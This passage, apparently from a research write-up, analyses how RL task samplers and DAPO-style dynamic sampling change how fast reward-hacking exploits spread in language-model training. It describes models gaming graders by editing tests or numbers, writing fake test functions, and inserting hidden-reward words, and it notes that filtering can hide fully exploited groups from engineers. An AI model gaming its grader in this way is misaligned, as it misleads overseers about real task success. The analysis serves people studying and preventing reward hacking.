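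This finding has two opposite implications for exploits. A noisy MaxMC score may miss the first success that the clean formula would pick out. It may also stay high after the exploit has taken over, because the sampler treats a fully exploited task like any other task with a high success rate. The score falls to 0 at saturation only if the critic predicts well.

Rutherford and colleagues preferred a score that needs no critic:

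learnability = p(1 − p)

Here p is the success rate over several attempts. The first factor, p, is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and the second, 1 − p, is the room for improvement. Their product is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome and is greatest at p = 0.5. An earlier result showed that in two simple settings, picking the task with the highest product gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

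The table shows how learnability changes as an exploit spreads. In the middle two columns, the task has no honest solution, so p is the exploit rate. In the last column, half of the rollouts without the exploit solve the task.

| Exploit rate | Learnability, no honest solutions | MaxMC after the first success, no honest solutions | Learnability, half of other rollouts solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
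| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

On a task with no honest solutions, learnability is almost 0 while the exploit is rare and rises 25-fold by the time half of the rollouts use it. Deng and colleagues define this point as the onset of hacking. The sampler therefore picks the task most often around onset and rarely during the long search before it.

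On a task the model solves half the time, the score only falls as the exploit spreads, because each exploit raises the measured success rate further above one half. So a learnability sampler amplifies exploits on tasks that are otherwise too hard and damps them on tasks of medium difficulty. The hard tasks are probably more worrying, since the model has no legitimate successes there that could be reinforced instead of the exploit.

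The rule that turns scores into sampling probabilities matters too. In Sampling For Learnability, the method of Rutherford and colleagues, the agent tries 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of its training levels uniformly from that pool for the next 50 updates. With the default of 256 levels per update, each level in the pool comes up about six times before the next evaluation. An exploited level can get into the pool, but it can't dominate training as it could under a rule that strongly favours the top ranks.

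Sampling For Learnability beat the regret-based methods in all four domains Rutherford and colleagues tried. But Mead and colleagues found that it did poorly in mazes where the agent sometimes has to fetch a key and unlock a door. They suggest that the final outcome of an episode may hold too little information for such levels. Level replay with either of the older regret estimates also did very badly in these mazes.

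Everything in the table assumes that success means earning the measured reward, but success can also be defined as reaching a separate goal. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) used a language model to write new levels for a survival game, each with its own goal. It chose levels for replay by learnability, using a success rate that counted only goals reached. The game also gave small rewards for everyday actions such as eating and collecting materials. Without a large bonus for reaching the goal, the agents collected these easy rewards and ignored the goal, so the levels looked too hard and their learnability scores were wrong. A bonus of at least twice the agent's usual return in the main game fixed this.

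Here the exploit caused the affected levels to be sampled less often, not more, because the sampler and the optimiser used separate measures of success. When both use the same faulty grader, as in most language-model runs, nothing lowers the score of an exploited task.

### The task sampler in the 147-environment run

Zarov and colleagues trained without a critic, so their version of level replay scores a task by the within-group advantages that GRPO already computes. After each visit, the score becomes

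score = 0.8 × (size of the advantages in the newest group) + 0.2 × previous score

A zero-variance group counts as 0, and a group that fails to complete does not change the score. The sampler then uses the same ranking formula as before with gentler settings of β = 1, which gives the top task twice the weight of the next, and ρ = 0.05.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this amounts to ranking tasks by learnability. If a fraction p of the group succeeds, the average absolute difference from the group mean is 2p(1 − p). Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, gives 2√(p(1 − p)). Both increase with p(1 − p), so a sampler that uses only ranks would order tasks visited once each the same way with either score. The division matters more when rewards have no fixed ceiling, because without it an exploit whose reward is several times the best honest score could give its task the largest advantages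 in the environment.

Replay begins late in this run, and may never begin in many environments, because the sampler draws untried tasks first. The 22 science and education environments alone held over 1.8 million tasks. But 200 steps of at least 200 groups each make at least 40,000 groups, and the run covered only 30,509 distinct tasks, so at least about 24% of the groups went to repeated tasks. Those repeats must come from small environments. The four industrial environments had 199 tasks in total, or about 50 each, and at an equal share of samples the model would get through 50 tasks in about 37 steps.

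If an environment has 50 tasks, all visited, and an exploit works on the five top-ranked ones, those five would receive about 48% of the environment's draws, compared with 10% under uniform sampling. These figures are calculated from the published rule, not observed in the run.

This effect multiplies with that of the environment sampler, which was a factor of about 2.8 for a 20-step climb without noise and 1.3 with noise. Together, the two samplers would give the five exploited tasks 6 to 13 times as many groups as equal sampling. If the exploit works equally well on all 50 tasks, the task sampler adds no further increase, because it can only move samples between tasks in the same environment.

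The task sampler can also produce a false sign of progress. Suppose the model uses the exploit in half of its rollouts on those five tasks and fails on the other 45. With even draws, the environment's mean reward is 0.05. Once replay sends 48% of the draws to the five tasks, the mean is 0.24, although the model has learned nothing. The environment sampler treats that rise as progress and gives the environment more weight. With only one or two groups per step, the rise would be hard to tell from noise, so the effect is probably small in a run of this size. The rise should be clearer in runs with fewer environments and more groups for each.

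Ranking can also favour an exploit in an environment where the model has failed every task, so that all the scores are exactly 0. If one rollout on one task then succeeds through an exploit, that task moves to first place and gets about 21% of the environment's draws instead of 2%. A later group in which every rollout fails cuts the task's score by 80%, but the score is still above 0, so the task stays in first place until another task produces a mixed group.

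This could matter for rare exploits. If an exploit works only on this task and appears in 1 rollout in 1,000, the chance of seeing it again within 100 steps, at equal environment weights, is about 4% when tasks are drawn evenly and 37% when this task is ranked first. The ranking would also make an honest first success more likely to recur. These figures would not hold if penalties for tool errors count towards the group's reward, because failed groups would then have some variance as well.

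### When the score never falls

Some levels keep a high score permanently because the agent cannot improve on them. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a pair of T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end in one and at the right end in the other, and the agent cannot see which maze it is in. It earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. Its best strategy across both is to guess, which earns 0 on average, while a policy made for just one of the mazes would earn 1. The regret is therefore 1 in each maze, and training cannot reduce it.

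If we add ordinary mazes that the agent can learn, with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, their regret is at most 0.9. A sampler that always picks the mazes with the highest regret ends up splitting its draws between the two T-mazes and never visits the ordinary ones, so learning stops even though most of the mazes are unsolved.

An exploited task, like a T-maze, has a high score that draws samples other tasks could have used better. But each mixed group makes the exploit more common, which eventually closes the gap and lowers the score. An exploited task is therefore less likely than a T-maze to be oversampled forever. It is more likely to do harm in the meantime, because the model learns something its engineers did not want, while the T-mazes waste samples but leave the agent's other skills as they were.

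A task's score can stay high indefinitely in some cases. Under MaxMC, this can happen after the grader is repaired, because the old record is out of reach. It can also happen when an exploit works only by luck, such as guessing on a yes-or-no task that should require a proof. If the model always guesses, p stays at 0.5 and learnability stays at its maximum of 0.25. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for levels with random outcomes and suggest combining learnability with a measure of learning progress, which would be about 0 on such a level. That should work for lucky guesses, but it would do little against an exploit that is still spreading, which scores highly on both measures.

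The remedy of Beukman and colleagues could make an exploit harder to remove. Their method first finds a policy for the highest-regret levels, then trains on the remaining levels while keeping the agent's behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise on the earlier ones. This is sensible for T-mazes, where the agent already does as well as it can. If the highest-regret levels contained an exploit, the method would preserve the exploiting behaviour while training on the others.

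### Saturation

Ordinarily, a reliable exploit spreads until nearly every rollout uses it, and these scores fall. MaxMC and learnability scores fall gradually as the exploit rate approaches 1. In the sampler of Zarov and colleagues, the score drops abruptly. One group in which all 16 rollouts use the exploit cuts the task's score by 80%, and a second brings the total cut to 96%. The environment sampler's score falls far more slowly.

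The task's score can temporarily rise again after falling. At an exploit rate of 99%, about 15% of 16-rollout groups still contain at least one honest failure, and each such group restores much of the score if the advantages are normalised. When 15 rollouts succeed through the exploit and one fails honestly, the honest rollout gets an advantage of −3.87, the most negative value possible in a group of 16. The task therefore returns to the upper ranks just after an update that has discouraged one of the last honest attempts.

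After that, the environment sampler adapts more slowly than the task sampler. For dozens of steps, the environment still receives more than its normal share of samples, but the task sampler now spends them on other tasks in the environment that still produce mixed groups. The model will be learning to solve some of these honestly, and the extra practice on them is useful. But if the exploit also works on tasks where the model has only begun to use it, those tasks will rank highly too, and replay could spread the exploit through the environment a few tasks at a time.

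## Dynamic sampling: what dropping all-correct and all-wrong prompts does to an exploit

Level replay samples a task more often when its rollouts earn different rewards. A prompt filter uses the same information more simply, to either include a group of rollouts in the update or drop it.

In a zero-variance group every advantage is 0, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Only the KL penalty, which some GRPO runs include to keep the model close to its starting point, still contributes to the update from such a group.

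Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, observed that the share of all-correct prompts kept growing during training. Fewer groups then contribute to each update, which makes the gradient smaller and noisier. Their remedy, dynamic sampling, is a loop:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate K rollouts for each.
2. Grade every rollout.
3. Discard each group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong.
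4. Put the surviving groups in a buffer. If the buffer holds too few for an update, go back to step 1.
5. Compute the advantages and update the model.

NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes an implementation that discards surplus mixed groups once the batch is full. It stops with an error if a set number of generation rounds (ten in the example configuration) do not fill the batch. It also keeps any group whose rewards vary, whereas DAPO's formula counts correct answers. The two tests can give different results when the reward includes more than correctness, such as a length penalty.

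Yu and colleagues added their techniques to plain GRPO one at a time, with dynamic sampling last. It raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest single gain in the series. *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller gains over GRPO across six mathematics benchmarks, 1.0 point for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for a 7-billion one, with about twice as many rollouts. We can't learn much about exploits from either result, because both teams trained on the same 17,000 mathematics problems, which Yu and colleagues had rewritten to have integer answers so that a simple rule could grade them.

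### Skipping prompts before the rollouts

When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with dynamic sampling, generating the rollouts took 156 of the 178 hours. Their method, GRESO, uses each prompt's history to skip it in advance. More than 90% of the zero-variance prompts in a typical pass through the data had already been zero-variance in an earlier pass. GRESO skips a prompt with probability

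1 − p^z

Here z is the number of zero-variance groups the prompt has produced in a row, and p is an exploration rate. One mixed group resets z to 0, and the run then tries the prompt at every opportunity. GRESO keeps separate values of p for all-correct and all-wrong prompts and adjusts them at each step so that about 25% of groups have zero variance, with twice as many all-wrong groups as all-correct ones. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it matched the accuracy of dynamic sampling with 6.3 million rollouts instead of 13.1 million and halved the training time.

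LEEPS, the method of Liang and colleagues, sorts prompts into two pools. The first holds prompts whose latest group was mixed, and LEEPS samples them in proportion to their learnability in that group. The second holds untried prompts and those whose latest group had zero variance. LEEPS estimates a success rate for each prompt in the second pool from similar prompts, measuring similarity by the model's internal representation of the text. It favours prompts with estimates near one half and prompts it has tried less often. It divides each batch between the pools so that about 90% of groups should be mixed. With the same number of rollouts, the smaller model scored 2.1 points higher with LEEPS than with GRPO, and the larger model scored 2.3 points higher.

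*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) lists several other predictors, including one that trains a small separate network to estimate a prompt's advantages. The important difference for an exploit is that a predictor changes which prompts the model attempts, while dynamic sampling draws prompts evenly and changes only which finished attempts the model learns from.

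### One prompt through an exploit's life

Consider a prompt with no honest solutions. A fraction h of the model's rollouts use an exploit and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. If the rollouts are independent, a group of K survives the filter with probability

1 − (1 − h)^K − h^K

| Exploit rate h | Groups of 8 that survive | Groups of 16 that survive | Average number of exploits in a surviving group of 16 |
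|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 99% | almost 100% | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 81% | 14.0 |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 15% | 14.9 |

Every surviving group contains at least one exploit, because without one all the rewards would be 0. Training on this prompt can therefore only make the model use the exploit more. While the exploit is rare, a surviving group of 16 usually contains one exploit with an advantage of +3.87 and 15 failures with an advantage of −0.26 each.

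The filter keeps or drops whole groups, so it favours medium difficulty much less strongly than learnability does. A prompt with an exploit rate of 0.2 survives almost as often as one at 0.5. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for discarding most very hard prompts, and proposes giving those prompts more rollouts. That would help the model learn legitimate solutions, but it would also make a rare exploit easier to find. At an exploit rate of h = 0.01, a group of 16 contains an exploit 15% of the time, and a group of 64 contains one 47% of the time.

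*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) changes dynamic sampling in a different way, by increasing the advantage of rare correct answers on hard prompts. If a faulty grader marks a rare exploit on an impossible prompt as correct, the exploit's advantage increases too, so the model would learn it faster.

If the model solves a prompt honestly half the time, the filter nearly always keeps its groups, with or without an exploit, and honest successes share the positive advantages with any exploits. If the model solves the prompt almost every time, an exploit earns the same reward as everything else in the group, so the filter discards the group and the exploit gains nothing from that prompt.

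### Dropping groups and refilling the batch

Suppose a run draws 1,000 prompts for one update. The model uses the exploit in half of its rollouts on 100 of them, and a fifth of the other 900 produce a mix of honest successes and failures. Dynamic sampling keeps about 280 groups, 100 with the exploit and 180 without it.

Exploited prompts supply 36% of the groups that carry a gradient, both before and after the filter drops the other 720 groups. Dropping alone should therefore perform much like plain GRPO, and there is some evidence that it does. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested Reinforce-Rej, which removes all-correct and all-wrong groups from a simpler algorithm that does not subtract the group mean. It averaged 56.4 on three mathematics benchmarks against 56.3 for GRPO with one model, and 28.5 against 28.4 with another. Most of the improvement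 over the simpler algorithm came from removing all-wrong groups, which carry a gradient in that algorithm but not in GRPO.

Refilling changes the size of the update. To collect 1,000 surviving groups, the run has to draw about 3,570 prompts. About 357 of these are exploited, 3.6 times as many as before. The number of honest mixed groups grows by the same factor, from 180 to 643.

The factor is 1 divided by the share of groups that survive, so it depends on the whole dataset. Zheng and colleagues found that this share could fall to about 20% late in training as the model mastered more prompts, which would make the factor 5. An exploit that appears late could therefore get more groups per update than if it had appeared early. Refilling also helps a rare exploit. At h = 0.001, the 100 exploitable prompts produce 1.6 useful groups per update without refilling and about 9 with it.

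These gains are per update. Refilling also multiplies the rollouts per update by 3.6, so the number of exploited groups per rollout stays the same. An exploit could therefore appear to spread faster when plotted against updates but not when plotted against rollouts.

Predictors like GRESO also increase the share of rollouts that go to exploited prompts. Zheng and colleagues report that more than 70% of groups were useful with GRESO. At that rate, exploited prompts would make up about 25% of the rollouts here instead of 10%. LEEPS could increase their share further because it also weights prompts within the mixed pool. If exploited prompts succeed in four of eight rollouts and the other mixed prompts in two of eight, the exploited ones get 43% of the draws from that pool, instead of 36% under even sampling.

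A confined exploit can gain a larger share of training even if no sampler changes the environment weights. With 147 equally weighted environments, each supplies 0.7% of the groups. If an exploit turns almost all of one environment's groups from all-wrong to mixed, and a fifth of the groups elsewhere are mixed, that environment's share of the mixed groups rises from zero to 3.3%. If a learning-progress sampler also raised the environment's share of draws to 1.9%, as in the 20-step climb calculated earlier, the environment would supply about 9% of the mixed groups.

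### What the loss divides by

The factor of 3.6 is based on the number of groups, but the exploit's weight in the update also depends on how the code averages the loss. The table uses the same 1,000 prompts and assumes all groups are equal in length.

| Treatment of zero-variance groups | Exploited groups in the update | Exploited groups' share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them and divide by 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
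| Drop them and still divide by 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Drop them and divide by the 280 survivors | 100 | 36% |
| Drop them and refill to 1,000 | 357 | 36% |

If the code averages the loss over only the prompts that remain, dropping prompts without refilling the batch gives the exploit the same weight as refilling does. Refilling then mainly reduces noise, because each update averages over more prompts with both correct and wrong answers.

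Even a real 3.6-fold increase in the gradient might matter little. Yu and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying every gradient by a constant has almost no lasting effect. But having more useful groups also reduces noise. If noise dominates the gradient, 3.6 times as many useful groups make the consistent part of each AdamW step about √3.6, or 1.9, times larger. This applies to any behaviour the useful groups reinforce, including an exploit.

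When a run splits each batch into mini-batches of a fixed size, refilling the batch gives the model more updates, each about as noisy as it would be without refilling. Yu and colleagues, for example, split 8,192 rollouts into 16 mini-batches and made one gradient update with each. If 28% of the groups survived filtering and the run did not refill the batch, there would be enough data for only four or five of those updates.

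Rollout length also affects how strongly an exploit is reinforced. Standard GRPO gives every rollout in a group the same weight regardless of length, whereas DAPO gives every token the same weight. Suppose half the rollouts in a group are exploits of 500 tokens and the other half are honest failures of 2,000 tokens. The exploits have half the weight in the standard GRPO loss but only a fifth in DAPO's. Token weighting therefore reduces the direct reinforcement of an exploit that works by skipping the work, and discourages the long honest failures more strongly.

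GRPO and DAPO also limit the relative increase in a token's probability in one step. DAPO raises that limit from 20% to 28% so that unlikely tokens can become more likely faster. If an exploit depends on one unlikely choice, such as starting to write a test function, going from 1% to 50% would take about 16 steps at DAPO's limit and 21 at the usual one. The limit removes the incentive to go further but doesn't prevent an overshoot. Even so, it means 3.6 times as many groups need not make the exploit spread 3.6 times as fast.

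### Saturation and the way back

Once nearly every rollout on a prompt uses the exploit, most of the prompt's groups earn identical rewards and the filter discards them. This ends most of the reinforcement on that prompt. It also removes the clearest evidence of the exploit from the training batch, because the discarded groups are those in which all 16 rollouts cheated. An engineer who reads only the rollouts used for training would see few of these prompts. NVIDIA's software offers a separate reward metric for the groups the filter keeps, which also excludes the discarded groups.

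The filter does nothing to reverse the exploit. If training on other prompts makes the model less likely to use the exploit, the groups become mixed again, and each mixed group pushes the exploit rate back up. If the exploit rate fell to 0.9, 81% of the groups would return to the batch.

In a run with a KL penalty, dropping saturated groups may even help preserve the exploit. The rewards in those groups give no gradient, so the penalty is the only part of the loss pulling the model back towards its earlier behaviour on those prompts. Filtering out the groups removes that pull. DAPO has no KL penalty, so this applies only to runs that add dynamic sampling to a version of GRPO that keeps one.

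Saturated prompts can also stay in the batch if the filter tests for any variation in reward. If the reward includes a length penalty, 16 successful exploits may earn 16 slightly different scores, so the filter keeps the group and the model learns to carry out the exploit in shorter responses.

How soon a prompt returns depends on the re-admission rule. Dynamic sampling keeps no history, so it tests a prompt again whenever the prompt comes up. GRESO may take much longer to test a prompt again. With p fixed at 0.5, it tests a prompt on one pass in eight after three zero-variance groups in a row, and on one pass in 32 after five.

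This memory also slows the discovery of an exploit. At h = 0.01 with groups of 16, the chance that at least one group survives in ten passes is 80% under dynamic sampling and about 40% under GRESO with p again at 0.5. GRESO therefore delays a rare exploit at first, then gives it more of the rollouts once its groups are regularly mixed.

GRESO uses separate exploration rates for hard and easy prompts. An impossible prompt counts as hard until the model finds the exploit, and as easy once every sampled response uses it. Zheng and colleagues found that the exploration rate for hard prompts began to rise later in training, as the model improved. That rise would speed up the search for exploits on impossible prompts, while the lower target for all-correct groups would limit how often the run revisits prompts the model already exploits.

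LEEPS uses the results of similar prompts, so an exploit on one prompt can affect how often it samples others like it. If the exploit succeeds half the time on a cluster of coding problems, LEEPS estimates a similar success rate for an untried problem near them and gives that problem the highest possible exploration score. This would be a good estimate for a legitimate skill, but it could also lead the model to more prompts with the same flaw. Once the exploit succeeds almost every time across the cluster, the estimated success rate approaches 1 and the score approaches 0, so LEEPS rarely samples those problems again.

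Repairing the grader may not bring the prompts back into training. On a prompt with no honest solutions, the rewards go from all 1 to all 0, and the filter discards the group in both cases, so the model gets no signal there to stop using the exploit. If the prompt does have honest solutions, recovery is possible but slow. At an exploit rate of 0.99, with half of the honest attempts succeeding, only about 8% of groups of 16 contain a success after the repair. GRESO would also carry over the prompt's long run of earlier zero-variance groups, so engineers should clear those counts when they change a grader.

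### Wrong reference answers as one-prompt exploits

A mathematics problem with a wrong answer in its answer key works like an exploit confined to one prompt, because the model earns the reward by giving the wrong answer and not by solving the problem correctly. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such an answer an inactive noisy label if the model never produces it and an active noisy label if the model sometimes does. When the label is inactive, every rollout fails, so the group's rewards have zero variance. When it is active, GRPO reinforces the wrong answer.

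They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 problems and replaced between 10% and 90% of the answers. Inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to write, while active labels were wrong answers taken from its current rollouts, so that it could still produce them as it changed. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on six mathematics benchmarks and 27.7 on three tests of science and general knowledge.

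| Share of wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

At 90%, active labels left the model worse than before training, while the model still improved a lot with inactive labels. The gap at 10% may be more relevant to a confined exploit, and there active labels lowered the mathematics score by 6.3 points more than the same number of inactive ones. Between 30% and 70%, the mathematics scores differ by less than two points, and most of the damage appears in the other tests.

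These runs used GRPO without dynamic sampling, so they measure the harm from reachable wrong answers without any added effect from the filter. The filter would probably remove the inactive labels, which only waste rollouts, and keep the harmful active ones. Suppose 5% of prompts have active wrong labels that always give mixed groups, another 5% have inactive ones, and 30% of the remaining prompts give mixed groups. The active labels then supply about 16% of the groups in each refilled batch.

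Yang and colleagues also derive a condition for wrong answers to win. In their model, the correct answer on a mislabelled prompt gains ground on the wrong one when

γ · (1 − ρ) · G_c − ρ · G_n > 0

Here ρ is the share of prompts with active wrong labels. G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabelled prompts. The factor γ measures how much learning the right answer on a clean prompt helps with a mislabelled one. It helps because all prompts train the same weights, and this fits their observation that accuracy on both kinds of prompt rose together early in training.

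This condition gives another way to check the effect of refilling. For the 1,000 prompts from before, we treat the 100 exploited ones as mislabelled, set γ to 1 and give every mixed group the same average advantage. Before filtering, the left side is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.08. After filtering and refilling, it is 0.643 − 0.357 = 0.286, which is 3.6 times as large and still positive. In this calculation, refilling changes the speed of learning but not its direction.

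The direction can change as the model masters the clean prompts. If only 5% of them still give mixed groups, the left side falls to 0.045 − 0.1, which is negative, even though the share of bad labels has not changed. The derivation assumes that the model can reach the correct answer and at first prefers it to the wrong one. It does not cover prompts that have no honest solution to compete with the exploit.

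Unlike most exploits, a wrong label is specific to its problem, so learning it should give little direct advantage on other prompts. Writing a fake test function, by contrast, could work on every prompt with the same flaw. The active labels were harsh in another respect, because Yang and colleagues kept updating them from the model's current mistakes, whereas a real answer key stays fixed.

Their remedy replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has been growing more common and has stayed the same across updates. With half the labels active and wrong, this raised the mathematics average from 35.5 to 41.9. But it would probably not catch a spreading exploit, because if the exploit always leads to the same answer, that answer would meet both requirements.

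Researchers disagree about how much faulty rewards matter in general. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts the outcome from the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. If the difference is positive, grader errors mostly slow learning, and if it is negative, incorrect answers come to dominate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with the prediction for a positive difference. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues instead that such errors seriously harm training.

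Part of the disagreement may come from how often the model gives the wrongly rewarded answer. In the last of these studies, one kind of noise replaces the reference answer with a random integer from 1 to 1,000. A model that seldom gives that number mostly produces all-wrong groups, which waste rollouts without teaching it anything false.

An exploit also changes the grader's error rate during training. Suppose a grader accepts every correct solution and, at first, 1% of incorrect ones, because only 1% of them use the exploit. The difference between the two acceptance rates is 0.99, which looks safe. If the exploit spreads to 90% of the incorrect solutions, the difference falls to 0.1 even though the grader itself has not changed, and the reward barely favours correct solutions over incorrect ones.

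## Whether extra samples make an exploit take over sooner

Samplers can give an exploited environment more groups, but mostly after the exploit has started to raise reward. The effect of these extra groups depends on how much the exploit has left to grow.

### A one-parameter growth model

Suppose an environment has no honest solutions. The model uses an exploit in a fraction h of its rollouts and earns 1 each time, while every other rollout earns 0. *SPPO* (2026) derives the advantages that GRPO gives to such rewards in large groups:

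exploit: +√((1 − h)/h)

failure: −√(h/(1 − h))

At h = 0.01, an exploit gets +9.95 and a failure gets −0.10.

Suppose also that a single parameter controls how often the model uses the exploit, namely the logit L = ln(h/(1 − h)). Each exploit raises L by its advantage times (1 − h), and each failure raises L by the size of its negative advantage times h. Averaged over all rollouts, the push on L comes to √(h(1 − h)). If the environment's sampling weight is w, with w = 1 for equal sampling, then

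dL/dt = w · √(h(1 − h))

A small change in L equals the change in h divided by h(1 − h), so

dh/dt = w · (h(1 − h))^(3/2)

The time the exploit takes to grow from h₁ to h₂ is then

t = (F(h₂) − F(h₁)) / w, where F(h) = 2(2h − 1)/√(h(1 − h))

F is −19.7 at h = 0.01, −5.3 at h = 0.1 and 0 at h = 0.5. At w = 1, the exploit therefore takes 19.7 time units to grow from 1% to 50% of rollouts, including 14.4 to reach 10%. The learning rate determines how many training steps are in a time unit, so only the ratios between these times matter.

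If a sampler triples the weight w once h reaches 0.1, the last 5.3 units before onset shrink to 1.8. Onset then comes at 16.1 units, 18% sooner. Even an unlimited weight from that point on could bring onset forward by at most 27%.

| Sampling weight on the exploited environment | Onset, large groups | Onset, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 19.7 | 32.6 |
| 3 once h reaches 0.1 | 16.1 (18% sooner) | 28.8 (12% sooner) |
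| 10 once h reaches 0.1 | 14.9 (24% sooner) | 27.5 (16% sooner) |
| 3 once h reaches 0.03 | 12.4 (37% sooner) | 23.5 (28% sooner) |
| 1.5 from the start | 13.1 (33% sooner) | 21.8 (33% sooner) |
| 3 from the start | 6.6 (67% sooner) | 10.9 (67% sooner) |

The last column replaces the large-group formula with the average update from a group of 16, using the multiplier that Bay and Yearick derived. While the exploit is rare, most small groups don't contain it, which lengthens the early stage and makes a late increase in sampling matter even less.

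The timing of the increase matters more than its size. Raising the weight by half from the start saves more time than multiplying it by ten at h = 0.1. The learning-progress rule of Zarov and colleagues reaches a threefold weight only at the end of a 20-step climb, so a saving of 18% is a high estimate for that case. But the same rule can raise the weight by half after a single exploited rollout if every earlier rollout in the environment had failed. Level replay can give a task about ten times as many draws after its first success. If the exploit works only on that task, onset comes 90% sooner in the model.

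### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that three times as many groups push L three times as hard. This may not hold with AdamW, as the effect of refilling the batch showed. The model also ignores chance. When h is low, growth depends on a few lucky groups, so two runs with the same settings can reach onset at very different steps.

In the model, every exploit with a nonzero starting rate eventually takes over, but real runs can settle at a lower exploit rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO updates that also depend on a reference model, and proves that under mild assumptions the success probability converges to a fixed point above the reference model's own. On a prompt with no honest solutions, the success probability is the exploit rate, so the proof supports the claim that GRPO amplifies the exploit, though not necessarily to 100%.

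The most important omission is honest success, which the experiments below suggest has a large effect.

### Starting frequency

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) planted an exploit in Llama 3.2 1B. The model wrote a story about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward if the story contained a particular word. The researchers did a separate 100-step run for each of six words. The last column of the table gives the growth model's predictions, with the time unit chosen to match the run for "midnight".

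| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of stories contain it | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 57 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 41 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 33 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 (fitted) |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 7 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 |

The model predicts the order correctly, but its prediction for "Tuesday" is far too optimistic. Small groups or a bad estimate of the starting rate would explain an error in that direction. All six shares are whole multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that the three rarest words appeared once, twice and three times in the initial sample, too few to estimate their rates reliably.

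Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits are slow to emerge but not safe. That seems right for these words, but six runs with no reported repeats can't rule out that some exploits are too rare to grow.

A second set of runs included a hidden reward for the word "silver" in tasks with explicit writing rules, such as using no commas. The share of responses containing the word typically stayed near 0%, then rose to about half over roughly 20 steps. In every run where the exploit took over, the within-group variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of takeoff. This is almost automatic, because the variance of a 0/1 reward peaks at h = 0.5 and Prime Intellect defined takeoff as the point where h crosses 0.5.

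Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, varied the starting rate by changing the examples a model imitates before RL. In their task, the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, but it can cheat by editing the numbers or the test file. They fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. With more cheating examples, hacking set in earlier in all three models. Every version of Llama 3.2 3B ended near an 80% hacking rate. In the two Qwen models, the 5% versions levelled off at about 19% and 40%, while the 10% and 20% versions reached 45–52%, so for these models the starting rate affected the final hacking rate as well as how fast hacking grew.

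Cheating also took hold much less readily than the growth model would predict. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when RL began without the imitation stage. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on 15,599 examples, about 1.2% of which showed cheating.

A higher starting rate doesn't guarantee an earlier onset either. Deng and colleagues found that a model could take considerably longer to reach onset if it hacked often before RL than if it rarely did, so something else must be slowing some exploits down.

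### Honest success as a competitor

Suppose that a fraction p of the rollouts without the exploit solve the task honestly and earn the same reward of 1. The growth equation becomes

dL/dt = w · h · √((1 − h)(1 − p)/m), where m = h + (1 − h)p

Here m is the average measured reward. When p = 0, this reduces to the earlier equation. When p is above 0, growth at low h is roughly proportional to h instead of √h, so the early stage is much slower. An exploit at 1% on a task the model solves half the time grows about a tenth as fast as the same exploit on an impossible task.

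| Honest success rate p, held fixed | Time from h = 0.01 to h = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.7 |
| 0.2 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 108 |
| 0.9 | 317 |

These figures are for w = 1 and large groups. They probably understate the protection, because p usually rises during training and the exploit's growth stops as p approaches 1.

Honest success also weakens the effect of a sampler that responds late. At p = 0.5, about 88% of the time to onset has passed when the exploit reaches 10%, so tripling the weight after that shortens the total time by only 8%.

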